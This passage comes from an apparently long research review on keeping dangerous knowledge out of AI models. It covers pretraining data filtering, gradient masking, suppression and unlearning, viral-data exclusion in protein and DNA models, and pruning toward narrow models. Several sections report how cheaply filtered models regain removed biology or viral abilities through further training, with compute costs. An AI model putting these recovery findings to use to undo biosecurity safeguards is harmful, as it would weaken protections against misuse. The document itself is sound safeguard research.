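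A more realistic test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to keep out. One filter removed only biology articles. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which contain some biology. Masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did, and it preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Masking needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same performance on general topics.

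A developer who uses masking gets two models from one training run, one with the removable part and one without, and could reserve the full version for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects. Its models have a large core and smaller modules. Each module is trained on one kind of data, and a developer can switch it on or off separately.

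*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. But it added removable parts to models that were already pretrained, so it doesn't show that gradient routing can confine knowledge of a subject to such parts during pretraining at that scale.

### Suppression during pretraining

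Filtering discards documents that could serve as examples of what a model should not learn. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further than filtering by training on false versions of the biology documents that another language model had written. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

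Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the discarded documents in a more direct way. They trained models on filtered text, with medicine as the forget domain. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a batch $B$ of medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. In its simplest form, with learning rate $\eta$ and strength $c$, that step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; B)$$

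A reversed step adds the gradient to the weights instead of subtracting it, as an ordinary step does. The reversed steps add about 2% to the compute. They also damage the model's knowledge of other subjects, but the 49 or so ordinary steps between them repair most of that damage. Such damage is a common problem when developers apply reversed steps to a finished model.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained each model further on medical papers from PubMed, a large database of biomedical literature, until it predicted such papers as well as a model that had never been filtered. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens this took, in millions:

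| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression raised the number of tokens needed about twentyfold, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. General performance barely changed. Loss on biology questions was 0.59 higher than without filtering, while document filtering alone raised it by 0.44.

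The unlearning method in the table, RMU, pushes a finished model's internal activations on medical text towards a random direction. It initially made the largest model far worse at predicting PubMed papers than filtering did, yet the model recovered after only 0.15 million tokens of further training. Poor performance immediately after an intervention therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long the effect will last. Similarly, newly trained probes could still recover information that adversarially trained encoders were meant to remove, even though the encoders' own adversaries did no better than chance.

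Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives to the reversed step, such as training the model to be maximally uncertain about medical text. None gave a better balance between resistance and general performance. They also found that it was important to keep separate records of past gradients for ordinary and reversed steps. When the two shared a record, medical performance looked much worse after pretraining, but most of the extra damage vanished within a few steps of further training, and performance on biology fell far more.

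In absolute terms, even the suppressed model recovered cheaply. The 2.09 million tokens were 0.01% of what it had read in pretraining.

### Why the recovery costs differ so much

A filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, and after 85 to 92 million in a similar one by Shilov and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues' models had still not recovered after 300 million. These results differ mostly because each group defined recovery differently.

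| Experiment | What the model had to do | Tokens after filtering | Tokens after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Answer biology questions | Resisted about 300 million | Less than a tenth as many |
| Shilov and colleagues | Predict Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million (biology filter), 92 million (strict filter) | 13 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Predict PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, with filtering |

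Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so PubMed's style was fairly new to it as well. The largest filtered model started with a loss only 0.21 higher. A little training on journal articles could close that gap without teaching the model much medicine.

Their own results suggest that this happened. They tested the models on medical questions when each one caught up on PubMed. For the filtered model with 521 million parameters, loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the further training and 1.54 above it afterwards. The model had recovered by their main measure, but it had not become any better at answering medical questions. The figure of 0.10 million tokens is therefore a poor estimate of how much training it takes to restore medical knowledge.

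The advantage of suppression also depends on how it is measured. When the researchers continued training their two largest models well past the recovery point, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the filtered ones. But by the end, the suppressed models were no worse at these questions than models trained with token filtering, which had caught up on PubMed much sooner.

Shilov and colleagues set a harder target, because their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and was good at predicting them. About 137 million of its 3.7 billion training tokens (3.7%) were biology. The filtered models needed 85 to 92 million to catch up, around two-thirds as many, because they had to learn most of the subject from scratch. The model trained with selective gradient masking also needed 92 million, so the method is no more tamper-resistant than strict filtering.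 Its advantage is that it preserves more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

The comparisons with unlearning differ for another reason. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a model trained on biology text, and its knowledge came back quickly. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, which is why RMU appears slightly better than filtering in their table.

Rathi and Radford found that their largest model needed nearly nine times as many tokens to recover from token removal as from document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of only about two. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was much stricter, catching 99% of medical documents but removing even more harmless ones, so token removal improved on it by less.

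Model size also has two opposite effects. Larger filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones, as the slowdowns measured by Rathi and Radford show. But larger models learn faster from any given text. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the further training needed to close this gap took a smaller share of the original compute as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's, document-filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens at the largest size than at the smallest. Filtering can therefore "work better at scale" in the sense that it creates a larger gap, even though larger models need relatively less training to close it.

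### A skill that came back quickly

The effect of filtering also depends on which domain is removed. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text filtered to remove the programming language Rust. Only 17.6% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of ordinary, unfiltered text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%, too close to tell apart reliably.

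The paper's figures imply that Rust makes up about 0.2% of the unfiltered collection, so the model recovered most of the skill from only around 1.1 million tokens of Rust in that text. At three points during the recovery, the filtered model had read between 13% and 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model had read when it predicted Rust terms equally well.

This is probably because general programming skill carries over to a new language, so the model mainly has to learn the new syntax and conventions. Song and Shmatikov's classifiers similarly came to represent race without being trained to, but a model is less likely to pick up an obscure fact about a virus this way. Filtering is therefore likely to protect less well against a dangerous skill made up mostly of ordinary skills, even if it works well against isolated facts.

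Computer security is a difficult case for the same reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that it is unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to the knowledge defenders need.

### What developers say about their own filtering

AI developers have published much less detail about their own filtering than is available for these experiments. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned removing harmful content before training, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

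The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports that Beam's developers removed duplicate passages, unnecessary personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. They leave filtering aimed at individual harms to future models, and describe a separate stage of safety training after pretraining. The report doesn't suggest that they tried to keep out dangerous scientific knowledge. Developers of biological models have been more specific, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of models trained without certain viral data.

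The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the training data as obstacles to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows that the filter itself need not take much computing. Mistakes are more expensive, because a company discovers them only after training a model and may have to train it again to correct them. Rathi and Radford suggest that companies that keep their models on their own servers could train a filtered model for the public and then add the missing material to a copy for trusted users. This would cost much less than training another model from scratch.

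## Models trained only on narrow data

A language model trained on filtered text still learns about almost everything else, but some models have much narrower training data by design. A protein language model learns only from proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid that scientists write as strings of letters. It is trained to fill in hidden letters. Developers usually publish such models for anyone to download, so they can't rely on controlling access. To make a model bad at predicting viral proteins, they mostly leave viral sequences out of the training data. Whether this works depends on how much the model can learn about viral proteins from the remaining ones.

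### Protein models without viruses

The most thorough test is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch. The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, and have between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Some learned from the full collection of 49.5 million proteins. The others learned from collections with one of four filters, each of which removes everything the previous one does and more:

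- Viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the proteins).
- Viruses that infect any organism whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi (0.26%).
- All viruses (0.88%).
- All viruses, plus non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones (4.8%).

The researchers tested three abilities. The first was filling in hidden amino acids, measured by the loss. The second was ranking mutations by their effect, measured by correlation with laboratory results. The third was predicting which distant parts of a chain touch when the protein folds, tested with a linear probe. The table shows how much worse the models did on viral proteins when their training data contained no viruses.

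| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in correlation for mutations | Change in precision for contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

An increase of 0.173 means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered one. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any size, and the largest filtered models got slightly better at predicting contacts. The filter is therefore very selective. Its effect also grows with model size, as Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

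The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also stopped training earlier than ESM-2's developers did. At 650 million parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training ended, so training for as long as ESM-2 might have produced larger effects.

### One family accounts for most of the loss

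The effect is very uneven across viruses, which the averages don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the increase in loss. They make up 3% of the viral proteins that the filter removed, but 18% of those in the test. These figures imply that the loss rose on average by roughly 0.75 for retroviral proteins and 0.05 for other viral proteins. A test with the same mix of viruses as the removed data would have shown a much smaller average effect.

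Mutation prediction shows the same pattern. For retroviruses, the correlation fell by an average of 0.34 across six laboratory datasets. The average fall across all 31 viral datasets was 0.124, but it drops to about 0.07 when those six are excluded. Retroviruses are also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation prediction got worse.

This is probably because the unfiltered models were good at retroviruses and poor at most other viruses. The largest had a loss of 1.05 on retroviral proteins and 1.64 on the next best family. Filtering tended to worsen predictions most for the viral families that the unfiltered model predicted best. Protein models in general are weak on viruses. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* (2025) found that leading models do substantially worse on viral proteins than older methods that compare a protein with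 its known relatives.

This limits the filter's value as a safeguard. The filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss by only 0.07 on viruses from official lists of dangerous pathogens. A filter can remove little ability from a model that would have had little without it, and someone who wants to predict how mutations affect a virus may not need a protein language model. None of the three tests measures whether a model could help anyone cause harm, and the researchers point out that nobody has established how such scores relate to risk.

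### What the permitted proteins teach

Guessing evenly among the 20 amino acids would give a loss of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. On a larger sample of viral proteins, the unfiltered model with 650 million parameters had a loss of 2.19, and the most strictly filtered one had a loss of 2.34. The filtered model therefore achieved about four-fifths of the unfiltered model's improvement over guessing, without training on any viral proteins. Part of that improvement comes from learning how common each amino acid is, which provides little information about viruses. The rest presumably comes from patterns that viral and non-viral proteins share.

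Mutation prediction depends more on the excluded data. Maiwald and colleagues compared how much the models gained as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viruses in the training data:

$$\frac{\text{gain of filtered models}}{\text{gain of unfiltered models}} = \frac{0.071}{0.196} \approx 36\% \;\text{(viral)}, \qquad \frac{0.231}{0.232} \approx 99\% \;\text{(non-viral)}$$

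So a larger model does learn something about viral mutations from the permitted proteins, but much less than it could have learned from viral proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) because it comes from only 31 viral datasets.

How much carries over also depends on what the model has to predict. At the two largest sizes, filtering hurt predictions of a mutation's effect on viral fitness more than predictions of its effect on protein stability. This makes sense if stability follows from physical rules that apply to all proteins, while fitness depends on what the proteins do in a particular virus.

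The strictest filter also removes 1.9 million non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. This made no measurable difference to the smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins by a further 0.086, about 1.5 times the increase from removing the viral proteins themselves. Some of the transfer evidently came from these similar proteins, which larger models were better at using.

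The models learned much less about one viral family from training on others. When the researchers removed only the viruses that infect humans from the training data, a 650-million-parameter model got worse on the removed families and hardly changed on the others. In this respect, viral proteins resemble the obscure biological facts in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

Further training on permitted data can also improve a filtered model. The researchers trained the most strictly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the difference between them shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. On a separate set of viruses, the training closed 33% of the gap. A developer who tests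 a filtered model only at release could therefore underestimate how well it will perform on viral proteins after ordinary, well-intentioned further training.

### Eighty dollars of computing

Training on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the abilities the filtered models had lost. Maiwald and colleagues counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They estimate that restoring the largest model's ability to fill in viral amino acids took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. Restoring mutation prediction took 5 to 7 exaFLOPs. At the same prices, restoring performance on the group of viral proteins that was slowest to recover would have cost about $15 for the 650-million-parameter model and about $1 for the 150-million-parameter model.

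The recovery went further than in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, because the model also regained its ability to predict mutations. When the researchers then trained it and the unfiltered model on the same laboratory measurements, the two models' correlations on viral proteins differed by at most 0.001. The recovered models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

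The paper also reports that larger models need more tokens to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford's results suggest. The evidence is good between 150 and 650 million parameters, where the computing needed to recover rose about tenfold while the model grew about fourfold. The evidence is weaker above 650 million. A 3-billion-parameter model needs 4.1 times as much computing per token as a 650-million-parameter one, so if both needed the same number of tokens, the larger one would take 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range.

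Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed constant, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost roughly $1,600 to $2,600. A determined group could afford that, so cost would be a substantial obstacle only if larger models also needed more tokens.

Computing is also cheap for language models. The researchers estimate that each training run O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models cost about $50. The more important difference is that O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be hard to collect, whereas most viral protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be combined with control over the models or the data needed to retrain them. They find it encouraging that their models needed data from a viral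 family to perform well on that family, because this means withholding such data could work. But it can only work for data that isn't already in circulation.

### Filters in published models

Two well-known biological models use filters of this kind. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2 learned from 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Its developers excluded viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which covers all human viruses. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), this weakened Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and the predictions researchers can make about them with it. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted to generate such viruses.

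The model has learned more than that description suggests. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 pretrained DNA and RNA models on viral genomes. For viruses of humans and other primates, the largest version of Evo 2 typically took about 1.82 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits for guessing evenly among the four letters. Part of this small advantage may come from letter frequencies and from the start of each sequence, which the model received as input. A model can predict single letters slightly better than chance and still be unable to write a working gene.

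Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues point out that Black and colleagues (2025), who improved some of Evo 2's abilities by training it further on excluded viruses, could not tell how much of the loss they had reversed.

EvolutionaryScale compared two models of the same size to test the effect of filtering the training data for *ESM3*, its protein model that appeared in *Science* in January 2025. It trained the open version without viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins, and trained the other on unfiltered data. By the company's own figures, the filter lowered the correlation for viral mutations from 0.28 to 0.17, but for other mutations only from 0.46 to 0.45. On viral mutations, the filtered model scored about the same as a standard table of how often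 amino acids replace one another, which contains no information about particular viruses.

Yet the filter barely affected predictions of how viral proteins fold. The average score fell from 0.60 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model had lost most of one ability involving the excluded proteins but almost none of another, so testing a filtered model on a single task can give a misleading impression of what it lacks.

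### A genome model that did well on viruses

Ye and colleagues also asked whether models could identify a virus's place in the family tree of viruses and the kind of host it infects. They froze each pretrained model, trained a small classifier on its embeddings of labelled viral genomes, and tested the classifier on viruses from genera that were not in the classifier's training data. Scores run from 0 to 100:

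| Model | Viruses in pretraining | Family tree, all viruses | Family tree, DNA viruses | Family tree, RNA viruses | Host, all viruses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucaVirus | Many kinds | 75.9 | 82.2 | 85.8 | 84.6 |
| AIDO.DNA-7B | None | 69.9 | 79.4 | 81.3 | 80.7 |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Only viruses of bacteria | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 81.3 |
| Genos-10B | None | 18.1 | 18.9 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
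| BiLSTM | No pretraining | 66.1 | 69.7 | 74.0 | 84.4 |

AIDO.DNA-7B performed nearly as well as a model trained specifically on viruses. Ye and colleagues attribute this to viral elements embedded in the genomes of other organisms. Some viruses insert their genes into a host's DNA, and copies passed to the host's descendants can persist for millions of years. A model trained on host genomes would then learn from viral sequences even though its developers had excluded every virus.

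The explanation is plausible and has some support, since large models got worse at viruses when the strictest protein filter removed non-viral relatives of viral proteins. But the researchers did not test it by removing the embedded elements and retraining the model. It also doesn't explain why Genos-10B, which has more parameters and was likewise trained without viruses, did so badly.

The BiLSTM, in the last row of the table, is a much simpler network that learned only from the labelled viruses. It scored within four points of AIDO.DNA-7B across all viruses and did better at predicting hosts. Every other model in the table also had a classifier trained on viral labels, so much of AIDO.DNA-7B's score may reflect what that classifier learned. The clearest sign that pretraining helped is AIDO.DNA-7B's lead of seven to ten points over the BiLSTM when the DNA and RNA viruses are tested separately.

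Classification is also an easier test of knowledge than prediction. *Beyond Nativeness* (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish viral proteins from others in protein models' embeddings, even though viral proteins are under-represented in the training data and the models predict them poorly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the variety of organisms in the training data matters more than a model's size. They trained small models on a mixture of human, multi-species and viral DNA. One with 436,000 parameters averaged 39.3 on the classification tasks, compared with 23.5 for a larger model of the same type trained without viral DNA. But viral DNA made up about a third of the mixture and may alone explain the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

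### Skills that build on other skills

These filters are meant to keep one subject out of a model that learns everything else in its field. A more ambitious approach is to train a model on only one task. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found in *On the creation of narrow AI* that this can make the task much harder to learn.

The experiment used an artificial task based on parity, which means whether the number of 1s in a list is odd or even. Each input has 64 random bits, and four separate groups of four bits matter. In the simple tasks, the network has to output the parity of one group. In the composite task, it has to output the parity of all 16 bits together. Extra input bits indicate which task to perform, but the network has to learn which of the 64 bits belong to each group.

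The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and 27 of them learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. Most of the 27 needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples, although composite examples made up five times as large a share of their training data.

Parity is difficult because there is no partial credit. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still can't do better than guessing, so training has little to build on. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the parities of the four groups, the composite answer is

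$$y = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4) \bmod 2$$

A network that has learned the simple tasks only needs to combine the four group parities it already computes to solve the composite task. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes these parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite task faster and more often than those with one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because mixed training also helped networks with a single hidden layer.

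The researchers call the task fairly contrived and don't know whether real skills depend on each other this strongly. They point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. The language model that quickly learned Rust is a more realistic example of the same principle.

This suggests that removing the simpler skills a dangerous skill builds on could keep it out of a model better than removing examples of the dangerous skill itself. But those simpler skills are often what make the model useful.

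### Skills that share neurons

If narrow training is inefficient, a developer could train a broad model and then cut it down. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two composite parity tasks, each with its own simple tasks. They tried to keep one composite task and remove the other by pruning, which means deleting neurons. To decide which neurons to delete first, they measured how much the loss on the wanted task changed without each one:

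$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|$$

Here $\theta_{-g}$ stands for the network's parameters with neuron $g$ switched off. The researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, then trained the network briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage.

Even after pruning had removed as many neurons as it could without doing too much damage to the wanted task, the networks could often recover some ability on the unwanted one. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting point. In some, the two tasks were separate enough for pruning to remove one completely. Ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping skills in separate neurons.

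The researchers got better results by adding such a reward before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Because of the square root, the penalty is smaller for a few neurons with large weights than for many with small ones, so training pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the network's ability to do the wanted task, and its ability to do the unwanted one did not return at any level of pruning. Gradient routing is meant to produce the same separation from the start of training.

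In a real language model, skills seem to be spread even more widely. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, deleting the neurons that seemed least important for Python worked no better than deleting neurons at random. The model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none this method could find.

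### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

Pruning was still an efficient way to make small specialised models. Michaud and colleagues compared it with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one.

The first test required networks to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning a large network that could recognise all ten digits achieved this with fewer examples, or fewer neurons, than the other methods. Aggressive pruning could consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but distillation and training from scratch could not.

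For Python, the researchers compared pruned versions of Llama-3.2-1B with small models trained from scratch and small models distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given model size and amount of Python text, pruning gave a substantially lower loss. That amount excludes the text used in Llama's original training, from which the pruned models had already benefited. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who already has a general model, but it leaves out the training needed to make one. The researchers describe the finding as tentative because they didn't tune the settings for each model.

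They also acknowledge that they never tested the digit and Python models on anything outside the chosen task, a gap that matters more for safety. A pruned Python model may still know a lot about history or chemistry, or be able to relearn it quickly. The parity experiments give reason to expect this, since unwanted skills often survived pruning there. Distillation on Python text is less efficient, but it starts with an untrained network, so the resulting model might have less unrelated knowledge. Pruning could therefore be the worst method for removing other knowledge, even if it makes the best specialist.

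Michaud and colleagues suggest that the prospects for narrow models depend on how general models work, which is still unsettled. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to copy the ones they want into a small model. If its abilities come from a single general algorithm, there may be no way to make a narrow model as capable in its own field as a general one.
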